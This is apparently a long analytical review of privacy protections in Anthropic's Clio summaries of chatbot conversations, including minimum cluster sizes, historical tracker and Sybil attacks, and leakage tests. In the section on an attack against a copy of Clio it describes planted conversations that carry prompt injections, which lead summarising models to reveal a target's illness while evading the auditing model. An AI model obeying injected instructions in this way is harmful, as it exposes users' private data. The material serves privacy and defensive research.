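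This happened so quickly because the number of possible cohort sequences multiplies each week. The data produced about 100 cohorts a week, so two weeks allow 10,000 sequences, far fewer than the 305,312 in the data, but three weeks allow a million and four weeks allow 100 million. Adding users also made each of them easier to identify, because if the minimum stays at 2,000, more users means more cohorts and therefore more possible sequences. The 33,872 cohorts in Google's trial would have allowed over a billion sequences after two weeks.

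A higher minimum reduced the number of unique sequences when Berke and Calacci varied it between 200 and 2,000, but even at 2,000, most people were identifiable within a month. Google could also have stopped updating the cohorts, but then advertisers would have had out-of-date information about people's interests.

The study is a reconstruction with old data, not an analysis of Google's trial, and it assumes weekly updates because Google had not fixed a schedule. The authors think they underestimated the risk because their dataset was small and included several sequences from the same device, and such sequences tend to be alike.

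Berke and Calacci also used Google's own test to check whether cohorts revealed race or household income. Browsing habits differed clearly by race and income, but the cohorts exceeded the 10-point limit no more often than random groups would have. One possible explanation is that FLoC was not very good at grouping people by their interests. Berke and Calacci warn that a better algorithm might reveal more.

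Google cancelled FLoC at the start of 2022, with little explanation, and proposed a different system, Topics. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025), which reviews the independent criticism of FLoC, also mentions the concerns that users had to trust a single company to enforce the minimum and that an attacker could isolate a person in a cohort otherwise filled with fake users.

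FLoC and Clio both group people's behaviour by similarity and rely on a minimum group size. Google also blocked FLoC cohorts it judged sensitive, whereas Clio's auditing model checks only how identifiable a description is. But FLoC needed this extra safeguard more, because it revealed each visitor's cohort to every website, while a reader of cluster summaries has to guess which cluster a person is in. Without cohort numbers attached to individual browsers, Berke and Calacci would have had no sequences to compare.

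### Many figures about the same people

In each of these cases, one person's data affected many things that an attacker could see: records from 16 courses, frequencies at thousands of markers, counts for every hour of the week, or a new cohort number each week. The size rule applied to each figure or release separately and did not limit what they revealed together. Ganta and colleagues demonstrated this composition problem with two hospitals. A larger minimum only means that the attacker needs more figures.

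*Anonymization*, a review of the field, explains that a fixed set of published summaries is generally harder to attack because the attacker cannot choose which questions to ask of the data. The attacker therefore typically needs many published figures or detailed knowledge about many other people.

One-off summaries of fresh samples lack some of what these attacks relied on. Most people in one Anthropic study will not be in the next, and the summaries have no equivalent of a weekly cohort number to track. Someone who has hundreds of conversations on one subject might be in several samples, but nothing in the summaries would show that they were the same person.

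Even with fresh samples, a single study can publish any number of figures about the same conversations. Every extra facet, and especially every breakdown of one facet by another, makes the release more like the edX data. No number of figures is certain to be safe. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) found that even a limited set of published statistics can be enough to reconstruct some people's records with certainty. In the same study, however, household data had many more columns but about as many published statistics, and many different sets of households fitted those statistics equally well.

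All these attacks used numbers or fixed categories, so they provide no evidence about descriptions written by a language model. In such a description, one phrase about leftover morphine could expose Ruth in a single release.

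## Tests of what cluster summaries leak without an attacker's interference

Anthropic, a researcher at Adobe and a team at Google have each run experiments that help show whether a naming model would copy a detail like Ruth's leftover medication into a description of 60 nurses. They looked for private details in cluster summaries, or for signs that a particular conversation had influenced the summaries. In all three experiments, nobody manipulated the clusters to bring out a particular person's details.

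### A model grades 5,000 conversations

In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model grade text at three stages of Clio's pipeline on the auditor's 1-to-5 scale. They counted text that scored 1 or 2 as containing private information.

| Stage | What the model graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before processing | Whole conversations | About 10% scored 1 or 2 |
| After facet extraction | Short answers about each conversation | About 1.5% scored 1 or 2 |
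| After naming | Cluster titles and descriptions | Almost all scored 5, a few 4, none 3 or below |

Anthropic's help page refers readers to this evaluation for details of its privacy testing. The figures describe the models of 2024.

The first two rows count conversations, but the third counts clusters, and the paper doesn't give the number of clusters. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size used in its cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make 50 clusters. If none of the 50 leaked, the true rate could still be up to about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Another table in the paper lists 25,000 conversations for the privacy run, without explaining the difference. That would make 250 clusters and lower the limit to about 1.2 per cent. At that rate, a release of 2,000 clusters could include about 24 with private information.

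The result also depends on the grader's accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues tested the grader on 1,237 examples. About half were harmless descriptions from a real Clio run, and the rest were harmless descriptions to which they had added fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information. The grader sorted 98 per cent of the examples correctly, making about 25 mistakes. Even if every mistake was a missed leak, it caught 96 per cent of the leaks. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that Clio's summaries rarely contained details of this kind. The 1.5 per cent figure for facet answers is less certain, because it is smaller than the grader's error rate.

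The grader is also the model that Clio uses as its final filter. If it fails to recognise a private detail, the filter lets the detail through and the evaluation does not count it. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a newer system for summarising conversations that separates the two roles. A model scores the privacy of finished summaries but does not influence what the system releases, and it is prompted not to treat the task as a formal privacy audit.

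These results don't show how much the minimum cluster size contributed. Between the second and third rows of the table, Clio grouped the answers, dropped small clusters and wrote the descriptions, and Tamkin and colleagues measured only the combined effect. Writing the descriptions might account for most of it. If 1.5 per cent of 5,000 answers contained private information, there were about 75 such answers, or one or two in each cluster of 100. A model summarising 50 answers is unlikely to mention a name that occurs in only one of them. Anthropic could test what the minimum adds by having Clio describe the clusters it would normally drop and comparing their scores with those of the larger clusters.

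### What a score of 5 means

Clio's scale measures identifiability, not sensitivity, and the examples in its prompt make an exception for public knowledge. A conversation about a well-known missing-person case scores 5 even though it names the person, while a case study of a named 14-year-old with family problems scores 1.

These are judgements about how a text would strike a reader. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compared the privacy ratings of 13 language models with those of 677 people, using texts from ten datasets. The people generally agreed little with one another, but the models could reproduce the overall human view fairly well. A 5 from a model may therefore be a good sign that most people would consider a description harmless. But Dana needs protection from Mr Oakes, who may be much more likely than the average reader to recognise her because he knows her timetable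 and has noticed that she avoids playground duty.

The choice of scale greatly affects how much private information a test finds. Before attacking their copy of Clio, Annamalai and colleagues ran its facet extraction on 100 invented medical conversations. With Claude 3 Haiku, the model Anthropic had used for this step, the facet answers still included the disease for 49 per cent of the conversations. They included the user's or patient's gender for 53 per cent, age for 22 per cent and symptoms for 27 per cent.

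These rates are far above 1.5 per cent, partly because every conversation was medical and partly because the two tests counted different things. The grader would not normally flag "a woman with lung cancer", but Annamalai and colleagues count her gender and illness as private because the privacy promise in Clio's paper is much broader than the one in Clio's prompts.

Both positions are reasonable for a single fact. A study of health questions would be useless if it removed every illness, and a disease that thousands of users share identifies nobody. But age, gender, illness and symptoms can act as a quasi-identifier in combination, so if one answer keeps them all, the later steps have to separate them.

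Models asked to protect privacy do not reliably remove even conventional identifiers. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (2024) tests six models on medical and legal documents. In one example, GPT-4o was asked for a private summary of a clinical text and still included personal details.

### Markers in 3,000 invented conversations

A test can avoid judgements about what is private by planting recognisable text in the data and searching for it in the output. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 one-message conversations on 24 topics and planted markers in them at a rate of 60 per cent. The markers were invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and short unusual phrases. A marker counted as leaked if it appeared in a published summary exactly as planted.

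Mehta's program grouped the conversations into 54 clusters by the words they used and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained markers, 50 had at least one in their summary.

Mehta then repeated the run with a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and with redaction, in which a program searches each summary for patterns, such as the format of an email address, and replaces any matches. This time no markers leaked, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. Mehta concludes that simple safeguards can eliminate the measured leakage, and recommends a minimum of at least 25.

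But Mehta never tested the two defences separately, and suggests doing so in future work. The published figures allow a rough estimate, which Mehta does not make. Both runs used the same conversations and clustering method. If they also produced the same clusters, the second run dropped the 22 smallest and kept the other 32, all of which contained markers. Only two clusters with markers did not leak in the first run, so at least 30 of the 32 larger clusters would have leaked before redaction. With the minimum cluster size alone, the leak rate would have been 94 per cent or higher, compared with 96 per cent without any defence.

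Almost every summary exposed at least one user, but any one user was unlikely to be exposed, since only 51 of the 1,835 markers (2.8 per cent) appeared in a summary. The average cluster had about 35 markers, and its summary typically revealed just one of them because it quoted only a few conversations.

On the same assumption, subtracting the second run's figures from the first's shows how the risk varied with cluster size:

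| Before redaction | 22 clusters below the minimum | 32 clusters above it |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 136 | 1,699 |
| Clusters that leaked | 18–20 | 30–32 |
| Share of markers leaked | 13–15% | About 2% |

The minimum therefore protected some people by removing the clusters in which each person's risk was highest, at about one in seven. The 22 clusters it removed were 41 per cent of the total but held only 7 per cent of the markers, and probably a similar share of the conversations, so less was lost than the number of clusters suggests. But in the clusters that remained, the minimum did nothing to stop the program from quoting someone.

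Redaction removed the rest, but the test made this easy because the program had been given patterns for what to remove. According to the paper, these covered strings that looked like the markers, as well as ordinary email addresses and phone numbers. Real identifying details often have no fixed format. Mehta gives the example of a developer described by home town and the date of a post about a start-up.

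Exact matching can also make redaction look better than it is. The paper's sample code removes email addresses, phone numbers and postcodes, with a comment that "addresses are hard". If a planted address ended in a postcode, the test would count the address as safe once the postcode was removed, even if the house number and street remained.

CanaryBench is useful as a test of the size rule because it shows what happens when summaries quote users and the minimum cluster size is the only safeguard. Mehta deliberately chose quotation as a bad case and advises companies never to use it in published summaries. The experiment does not show how often Clio leaks, because Clio writes its own descriptions instead of quoting users.

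### Detecting one conversation among a hundred

Mehta's test can detect a conversation only if part of its text remains in the summary. A conversation might also affect a summary less visibly, by shifting its topic or emphasis. Liu, Cohen and colleagues looked for such effects in *URANIA* (2025), while developing a system with a differential privacy guarantee. They built a simplified version of Clio for comparison, since Anthropic has not released its code.

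The researchers invented one sensitive conversation about health and 99 others about food, travel, homework and less sensitive health topics. They ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half the runs. After each run, they turned the summaries into embeddings and recorded how close the nearest summary was to the sensitive conversation. If that conversation influenced the summaries, the nearest summary should tend to be closer in the runs that included it.

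The reported result is an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen run with the conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 would mean that runs with the conversation always scored higher. The AUC was 0.58 for the simplified Clio and 0.53 for the differentially private system.

The experiment is too small to establish the clear difference that Liu and colleagues see between the two systems. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.04. The simplified Clio's AUC of 0.58 is therefore only weak evidence that it leaked anything, and the gap between the systems could easily be due to chance.

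The experiment cannot show whether a minimum cluster size helps, because the simplified Clio does not have one. It also lacks the auditor and the instruction to leave out personal information. The low score despite these missing protections may only mean that the attack was poor. Liu and colleagues call their test simple, say they generated the conversations casually, and write that a more sophisticated experiment might do better.

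The measure is also crude. Some of the other 99 conversations were about health, so a summary could resemble the sensitive conversation whether or not that conversation was included. A single phrase about leftover morphine might also barely change the embedding of a description of 60 nurses.

Annamalai and colleagues point out that tests of this type assume an unusually well-informed attacker, who knows every conversation except the target's. The scoring method also requires the text of the target conversation, so someone who has that text could learn only that it was in the data. Assuming such an attacker is sensible when checking a mathematical guarantee, which has to hold against any attacker. Mr Oakes, however, knows Dana but not what she wrote.

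### Leaks that these tests would not register

Language models usually paraphrase, and a search for exact strings misses paraphrases. A naming model might change "90-year-old man" to "elderly man" and "pyelonephritis" to "kidney infection". A search for the original words would find no leak, but a neighbour who knew which man was meant would still learn about his illness. Mehta therefore describes the result of exact matching as a lower bound on the risk.

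Clio's grader can recognise paraphrases, but it is less reliable when each detail is ordinary and only the combination identifies someone. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 summaries from which their attack had extracted a patient's disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave a score of 5 to more than half of them, on the grounds that age and gender are common information and the symptoms were generic.

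Another way to test a text's privacy is to try to learn something from it, rather than grade how private it looks. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) does this with ChatGPT conversations, prompting a model to predict users' demographic characteristics from them. Such logs keep one user's messages together, so they reveal much more about a person than a cluster summary does. To adapt the method to summaries, testers could invent a set of users, write down what an employer or neighbour would know about each, and ask a model to work out which cluster each person was in and what they had asked. They could repeat this with minimums of 10, 50 and 500 users to measure how much the size rule protects people from readers who know them, which none of the three experiments did.

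None of these tests included someone who tries to influence the summary, either. Clio's evaluation used a sample of real traffic from one week in November 2024. In a cluster of 100 unrelated users, the naming model has 99 other answers to write about, which helps protect Ruth's. Someone who writes most of the conversations in her cluster can remove that protection, and those conversations will still count toward the minimum cluster size as if they came from ordinary users.

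## When an attacker supplies most of the cluster

Suppose Mr Oakes suspects that Dana has asked Claude about an illness. He opens 49 accounts and uses each one to ask how a teacher should tell a school about a diagnosis. If both of Anthropic's minimums are 50 and Dana's conversation joins his 49, the cluster meets them. Mr Oakes knows what he wrote, so anything else in the description probably came from Dana. Seeing the cluster published also lets him infer that it has a fiftieth member, because Anthropic would otherwise have dropped it.

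### Counting only the members an attacker does not control

A minimum of C protects Dana only if the other C − 1 members are independent of the attacker. *Prio* (2017), which describes how to add up figures from many devices without revealing any individual figure, makes this condition explicit. If m of the n participants are malicious, the number that has to be "large enough" is n − m. A size rule checks only n. In Mr Oakes's cluster, n is 50 but n − m is 1, so Dana is effectively in a group of one.

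Statistical offices face a milder form of this problem when members of a cell pool their figures. It is milder because separate firms or people have to agree to pool, while one person can open extra accounts alone.

Other teachers who had asked the same question would protect Dana. If ten of them were in the cluster, it would appear with or without her, and Mr Oakes could not tell whose details he was reading. The attack therefore works best on rare subjects, where few genuine conversations would fall into the same cluster as the planted ones.

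Security researchers call fake participants Sybils. *STAR* (2021), a design for releasing only values that enough people have reported, calls Sybil attacks an "unavoidable consequence" of any system that relies on such a threshold. The design tries only to limit how long an attacker has to carry them out. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), about a Google system, similarly concludes that a planned k-anonymity feature suits only customers willing to trust the server's operator, because fabricated inputs can make a group look larger.

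Fake users could have made a FLoC cohort smaller. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) gives an example in which two fake users join a cohort, making it large enough for the server to split. One of the new cohorts contains both fake users and one real user. The attacker invented the fake users' browsing histories to match that cohort, so those histories are a rough guide to the real user's.

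### Padding a group in older databases

Researchers had found ways to get around minimum group sizes by the 1970s. A typical statistical database then answered questions about groups of records but refused if the group was too small. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) gives the example of an invented university department with 12 employees and a minimum group size of two. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database will not give the total salary of female computer science professors. But it will give the total for all five women, which is $90,000, and the total for the four who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

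This is differencing again, but the paper also shows how to make it work when the groups are smaller than the minimum. The questioner adds the same unrelated people to both groups, and they cancel out in the subtraction. Denning and colleagues call these people a mask, because they serve only to bring the groups up to the minimum.

A questioner can also use the same group, called a general tracker, to find information about anyone in the database. In the example, the seven men can serve as the tracker. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, the women (including Dodd) earn $90,000, and the whole department earns $194,000. The first two figures both include Dodd's salary, so adding them and subtracting the third leaves what she earns. If the database holds n people and the minimum group size is k, any group of between 2k and n − 2k people works as a general tracker.

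To ensure that no such group can exist, k must be more than a quarter of the database, which forbids questions about more than half of all possible group sizes. More complex trackers can still work. In a 1982 textbook, Denning concluded that controls on group size alone are "doomed to failure".

The textbook also describes an earlier attack that is more like Mr Oakes's. Hoffman noticed in 1977 that anyone who could add records to a database could defeat its minimum by adding dummy records to the group they wanted to see. Denning did not consider this a serious threat to many systems, because people who could only ask for statistics could not add records. A chatbot company can't rely on that separation, because anyone who reads its published summaries can also open an account and start a conversation.

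### An attack on a copy of Clio

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether planted conversations could reveal what a particular user had told a chatbot. They attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built, rather than Anthropic's live system. As targets, they used 100 medical conversations that a model wrote from synthetic patient records, each mentioning the patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history. In each run, they mixed one of these with 1,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and set the number of clusters so that the average cluster held 50 conversations.

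The attacker knew the target's age and sex, one symptom, the minimum cluster size and a list of possible diseases. He wanted to find out which disease the target had mentioned. He planted one conversation fewer than the minimum, all resembling what the target might have written. The planted conversations also contained instructions for the models that process them, a technique called prompt injection. This goes further than Mr Oakes's attack, which depends on the naming model happening to mention Dana's details.

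In the most cautious version of the attack, the attacker named a disease only if a published summary appeared to reveal it, and otherwise gave no answer. The results depended heavily on which models ran the copy of Clio:

| Models in the copy | Planted conversations joined the target's | Attacker answered | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 20% | 100% |
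| Gemma | 46% | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65 per cent comes from the Qwen models, the most exposed of the four families. The Claude figure is more relevant to Anthropic, whose prompts were written for Claude, although the copy used a newer naming model than Clio did in 2024. A perfect score on only 17 answers is also not very precise, since an attacker who was right 84 per cent of the time would get all 17 right about once in twenty tries.

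Even so, the summaries clearly revealed information about the targets' diseases. A model that guessed the disease from age, sex and symptom alone was right for 22 per cent of all targets. On the 17 targets for which the attacker gave an answer with Claude models, such guesses were right less than a quarter of the time. An attacker who used a model to read all the summaries and always gave an answer was right for 39 per cent of the targets with Claude and 81 per cent with Qwen.

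The attack worked much less often on larger datasets. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms and the copy ran on Claude models, he could answer for 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. A dataset of 1,000 conversations produces only about 20 clusters, so the planted conversations have a good chance of landing in the same cluster as any medical conversation. With about 2,000 clusters in a dataset of 100,000, they have to resemble the target's conversation much more closely.

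The last figure is two people out of 100, so the true rate could be from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a few people is a serious breach, because a privacy system should protect everyone, not only the average user. This is the right standard for a guarantee. But the fall from 26 to 2 per cent matters a great deal when estimating how much harm the attack might do, especially as Anthropic's 2026 studies each used about 250,000 conversations.

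Planting more conversations did not solve the attacker's problem. Increasing the number from 49 to 1,000 raised the share of cases in which they clustered with the target's conversation from 5 to 9 per cent. But the naming model reads only 50 answers, so the target's answer would have about a 5 per cent chance of being among them. The cluster would also be large enough to appear without the target, so its publication would no longer indicate that the target was in it.

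The main experiments left out Clio's auditing model, but it would not have helped, since it flagged none of the 163 leaking summaries. A stronger Claude model did no better. The researchers also designed a version of the attack to produce summaries that would look harmless to a human reviewer. With Claude models, this version worked for 25 per cent of targets, compared with 26 per cent for the original. The researchers measured how often these summaries mentioned an age, sex or symptom, but did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything odd.

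The researchers also tested the attack outside medicine, using 100 invented requests for help with an app, each containing a secret access key. The attacker recovered 56 of the keys. In the other 44 cases, the facet step had not preserved the key. However, the invented users had asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the facet step more likely to preserve it.

All of these results assume that the dataset contains the target's conversation, which the researchers put there, and every planted conversation. In a real study, random sampling would determine whether each of these conversations was included.

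### Whether anyone could do this to a real study

After the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. Anthropic also discusses planted conversations in its published threat model. It says it reveals the sampling window only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what Anthropic was studying. The conversations would then have to be randomly sampled, form a cluster that met the minimums, and pass automated and human review. The company considers this possible, but "far out of proportion to the reward".

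In 1980 Denning proposed that databases protect privacy by answering questions from random samples, so that a questioner could not control exactly whose records were in a group. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000 and requires at least 50 conversations per cluster. An attacker would need to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled.

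| Sampling rate | Planted conversations needed, minimum of 50 | Planted conversations needed, minimum of 500 | Chance that the target's conversation is sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 490 | 4,990 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 4,900 | 49,900 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49,000 | 499,000 | 0.1% |

These rates are assumptions because Anthropic does not publish its own. The figures for planted conversations are averages. An attacker who planted 49,000 would typically get between 42 and 56 into the sample, and would therefore need to plant somewhat more to be reasonably sure of reaching 49.

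Even if the target's conversation is sampled, the attack usually fails. At the 2 per cent success rate for 100,000 conversations, and with one in 1,000 conversations sampled, an attacker who already knows the target's age, sex and five symptoms would have about a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that people already send Claude large numbers of messages from fake accounts. They cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities. At the campaign's peak, the operators sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At that rate, sending 49,000 exchanges would take less than half an hour.

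An exchange is not necessarily a whole conversation, though, and the report does not say whether these accounts were on the consumer plans that the 2026 studies sampled. Anthropic also detected the campaign and banned accounts. Still, the example shows that requiring a minimum number of accounts would not stop a well-funded attacker. If 49,000 conversations came equally from 3,500 accounts, a random sample of 49 would usually include 48 or 49 different accounts.

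However, buying more accounts does not let an attacker make Anthropic sample the target. At odds of one in 50,000, he would have to try 50,000 targets to expect one success. If each target needed its own 49,000 planted conversations, he would have to plant about 2.5 billion. By comparison, the Alibaba campaign produced about 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. So large-scale account abuse weakens Anthropic's argument about the effort of planting conversations, but not its argument about sampling.

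Annamalai and colleagues also reply that outside researchers now choose the questions, so they or their acquaintances could plant conversations to match. Anthropic considers a malicious researcher who tries to misuse the study design and, separately, an attacker who plants conversations without knowing the design. According to Annamalai and colleagues, neither the threat model nor the 2026 audit covers someone who can do both. Such a person might also guess the study's timing. For example, Anthropic chose the window for METR's study to include the release of a new Claude model because METR wanted to compare usage before and after it.

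Inside knowledge would save the attacker effort, but it would not put the target's conversation in the sample. A higher sampling rate would improve the attacker's odds more. A study limited to a rare kind of conversation might have to sample one in ten to get enough data. An attacker would then need only 490 planted conversations, and the target would have a 10 per cent chance of being in the sample.

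Human review is a weaker defence than sampling. Anthropic says that nobody, including its own staff, sees the conversations when it uses Clio for research. Reviewers read only titles and descriptions, which do not show whether 50 accounts belong to 50 people or to one person and Dana. The company's safety staff can look for people running many accounts in their separate searches for abuse. Tamkin and colleagues report that one such search found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play, and staff concluded that the accounts were coordinated. A cluster can therefore contain many accounts without many independent people behind them, though Anthropic sometimes detects the coordination.

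Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to make it harder to recognise the software that users work with. This would also help against planted conversations. If the minimum rose from 50 to 500, an attacker would need to plant ten times as many. If the naming model still read only 50 answers, it would have a one-in-ten chance of reading the target's.

Anthropic is justified in calling the attack impractical for a large study with a low sampling rate. But that judgement depends on how the company runs each study and how much an attacker is willing to spend, so it must be reassessed for every release. It would not justify a promise that nobody can isolate a user in a cluster that meets the minimum.

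To make that promise, Anthropic would need to know that enough accounts in each cluster belonged to separate people who were not working together. Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity, but it describes doing so when it detects signs of abuse, and verified users can still work with others. Differential privacy does not need this assumption, because it limits each person's influence on the published text even if an attacker controls everyone else in the cluster.

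## What companies publish and what an outside audit found

An attacker who plants conversations needs to know or guess the minimum cluster size. Some companies publish theirs, and the sizes differ widely. Anthropic has also let an outside team test its protection on real conversations by trying to identify users from the summaries.

### The minimums in use

Anthropic does not say how many accounts a cluster needed in its 2026 studies, but it does give minimums for its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. For the September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations from one week. Their system keeps a cell, such as a country or one task within a country, only if it has at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts. Groups of requests with model-written descriptions need at least 500 conversations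 and 250 accounts. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) used the same minimums in the January 2026 edition.

OpenAI has published one minimum group size, 100 users. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues compared ChatGPT use with data on users' jobs. They worked in a "clean room", a closed computing environment that kept individual records from them. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, confirms that results left the clean room only for groups of at least that size.

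OpenAI now also publishes Signals, a regularly updated set of statistics on ChatGPT use. OpenAI (2026) promises "strict aggregation thresholds" but gives no number. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the company sorts messages into predefined categories and adds noise to provide differential privacy. It does not publish ε, the number that sets the strength of that protection, so outsiders cannot tell how strong it is.

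*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a Microsoft study of conversations with Bing Copilot, reports only figures that cover more than 200 users, a limit the researchers set themselves.

| Publication | Minimum | What it counts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues, countries and tasks | 15 and 5 | Conversations and accounts | Fixed |
| Appel and colleagues, groups of requests | 500 and 250 | Conversations and accounts | Free text |
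| Anthropic, 2026 studies | Not disclosed | Conversations and accounts | Both |
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, job data | 100 | Users | Fixed |
| OpenAI, Signals | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Fixed |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | More than 200 | Users | Fixed |

Anthropic requires 50 times as many accounts for free text as for fixed labels. The reports don't explain the gap, but there is a good reason for one. A model-written description can include a detail like Ruth's leftover morphine. The fixed labels for tasks, such as "modifying software to correct errors", can't include such details because they come from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and were written before any of the users typed a word.

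Under both pairs of minimums, one user could still have written 11 of the 15 conversations in the smallest permitted cell, or 251 of the 500 in the smallest group of requests.

Five accounts is also a small number when the cell covers a small place. Tamkin and colleagues did not support geographic analysis in 2024, but the Economic Index has included it since September 2025, based on the location of each user's IP address. Suppose a remote region has six funeral directors, and a cell shows that five accounts were used to get help with a task that only funeral directors do. Each of the six then has a five-in-six chance of being in the data. That would do little harm because the label describes ordinary work, but the same arithmetic would apply to a more sensitive label.

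The Economic Index has two more cut-offs, 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region. Appel and colleagues explain that they leave smaller places out of their charts because the estimates would be too uncertain. Readers could easily mistake these cut-offs for privacy rules. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) adds that the company applies them only at a later processing step, not to the raw file, which it also publishes. In that file, the minimums that protect people in small places are 15 and 5.

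The contributors to a statistic can be companies as well as people. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), about Microsoft's Copilot for businesses, compares banking, manufacturing and consulting using conversations from 5 to 11 selected companies in each industry. Microsoft's privacy staff reviewed the aggregate figures before release. To protect the banks, a statistical office would count at most 11 contributors to the banking figures, no matter how many employees' conversations were included, and would check whether one bank dominated.

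### The August 2026 release

The three outside teams in Anthropic's 2026 pilot wrote their own questions and first tried them on WildChat, where they could compare the model's answers with the conversations. Anthropic then ran the final versions on Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude, Oxford how they feel while using it, and METR how much time it saves programmers. Oxford's subject is more personal than a list of occupational tasks.

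Anthropic staff read every open-ended cluster before passing the results on, and redacted or removed some of them:

| Team | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

In all three studies, the affected clusters were larger than average. A higher minimum would therefore have been a poor substitute for the reviewers, since it removes the smallest clusters first. Anthropic says it withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, but it does not say how many clusters, if any, the reviewers changed to protect someone's privacy. That number would show how often a private detail had passed the minimums and the auditing model and reached the last check.

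### Two weeks at Imperial College

Before making the data public, Anthropic gave the clusters and its threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to test. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, and did not identify any users or find any other violation of the threat model.

It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. Many programmers use Claude through other software, which can send its own text along with the user's request. If thousands of unrelated people use the same tool, that text recurs throughout their conversations, and the cluster description may repeat or closely paraphrase it. Anthropic gives the example of a description that follows the set-up instructions of a code-formatting tool.

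This exposed nobody, because the project has many users and the lab could not connect any of them with the cluster. But it shows that distinctive wording can pass through all of Clio's layers, including the staff review. Clio's instructions forbid proper nouns, but readers can still recognise a tool or a person from a description without them.

Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, which it calls the most effective remedy. It will also have the model write descriptions that repeat less of the conversations' distinctive phrasing. Before releasing future data, it will try the lab's method on that data.

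Only the change to the descriptions addresses the cause, which is that the model repeats what it reads. A higher minimum might not have hidden this project, because a popular tool can have enough users to pass it. But it does address Anthropic's main worry, that a company's private software might appear in the same way. A program with 300 users could not fill a cluster that required 2,000 accounts, although its users could still be part of a larger cluster.

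It would do less for Ruth. Her detail is in only one conversation, which a cluster of any size can include, while a tool's text is in most of the conversations in its cluster. Less distinctive descriptions would protect her too, but they would also tell researchers less. If Anthropic makes the change by adding an instruction to the prompt, it will again depend on a model following it. Trying the lab's method before each release is also useful because it tests the finished text, but it can find only things that someone can look up, such as public software.

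### Whom the threat model covers

The threat model describes an attacker who wants to cause one of the harms on Anthropic's list, such as linking a named person to a conversation. Anthropic borrows the UK data protection regulator's idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any publicly available resource to identify someone.

This attacker can draw on a great deal:

- all the published data, including Anthropic's other datasets
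- the clustering method and prompts much like the ones Anthropic uses
- each study's questions, the number of conversations sampled and the length of the sampling period
- the open web, news archives, social media and public records
- the most capable AI models, and some money to run them

Anthropic assumes that no part of the method is secret. This is a stricter assumption than UK statisticians make when they keep their thresholds confidential, although Anthropic has not published the minimums for these studies either.

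The main limit is that the attacker knows only what a member of the public could reasonably find out. This excludes most of what makes Mr Oakes dangerous to Dana, or the ward manager to Ruth. Colleagues, relatives and former partners often know things that no search would find, and they may have more reason than a stranger to look. No publisher can list everything such people know, so it is understandable that Anthropic limited the attacker to public knowledge, but the audit therefore provides little evidence about the risk these people pose.

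Anthropic also leaves facts about large groups out of its threat model, and it does not count recovering a suppressed figure or recognising a tool as a harm in itself. It considered planted conversations and malicious researchers but judged neither a serious risk. The threat model does not cover Anthropic's internal use of the system or the security of its servers.

Anthropic updated the threat model after the audit, and the published version cites the lab's discovery as an example of what is not a privacy harm. The company says the discovery was already outside the threat model before the update. Readers of the appendix can't check this, because it contains only the updated version.

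### Combining the studies

Anthropic argues that attackers gain little by combining studies, partly because the studies cover separate time windows, but those windows overlap. All three pilot studies used conversations from April and May 2026. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, in which Anthropic began sampling some conversations every day, covers the same two months.

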